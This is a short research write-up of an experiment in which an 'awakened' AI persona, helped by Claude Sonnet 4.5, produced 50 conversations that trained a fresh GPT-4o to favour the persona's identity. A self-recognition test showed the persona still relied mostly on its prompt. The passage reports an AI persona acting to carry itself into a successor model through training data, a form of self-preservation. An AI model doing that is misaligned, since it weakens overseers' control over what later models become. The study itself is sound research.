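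Kulveit tested whether such a persona could do better with help. He trained a version of GPT-4o to support an awakened persona from Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed this persona about what a successor should keep, and the two produced 50 conversations as training data for an ordinary copy of GPT-4o. Before training, that copy rated the awakened identity 1.08 points below the average of six alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2. Afterwards, without any prompt describing the persona, the copy rated that identity 1.38 points above the average. The same conversations had a much weaker effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which rated the identity 0.25 points above the average before training and 0.42 points above it afterwards.

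In a second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick out its own. When the other answers came from the new model with the persona's prompt, the original was right 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. The prompt alone could explain this result, because when an untrained GPT-4o had the same prompt, the original mistook that model's answers for its own 78% of the time. When the newly trained model answered without the prompt, the original was right 98% of the time. The 50 conversations had passed on a liking for the persona, but the persona itself still depended mostly on its prompt.
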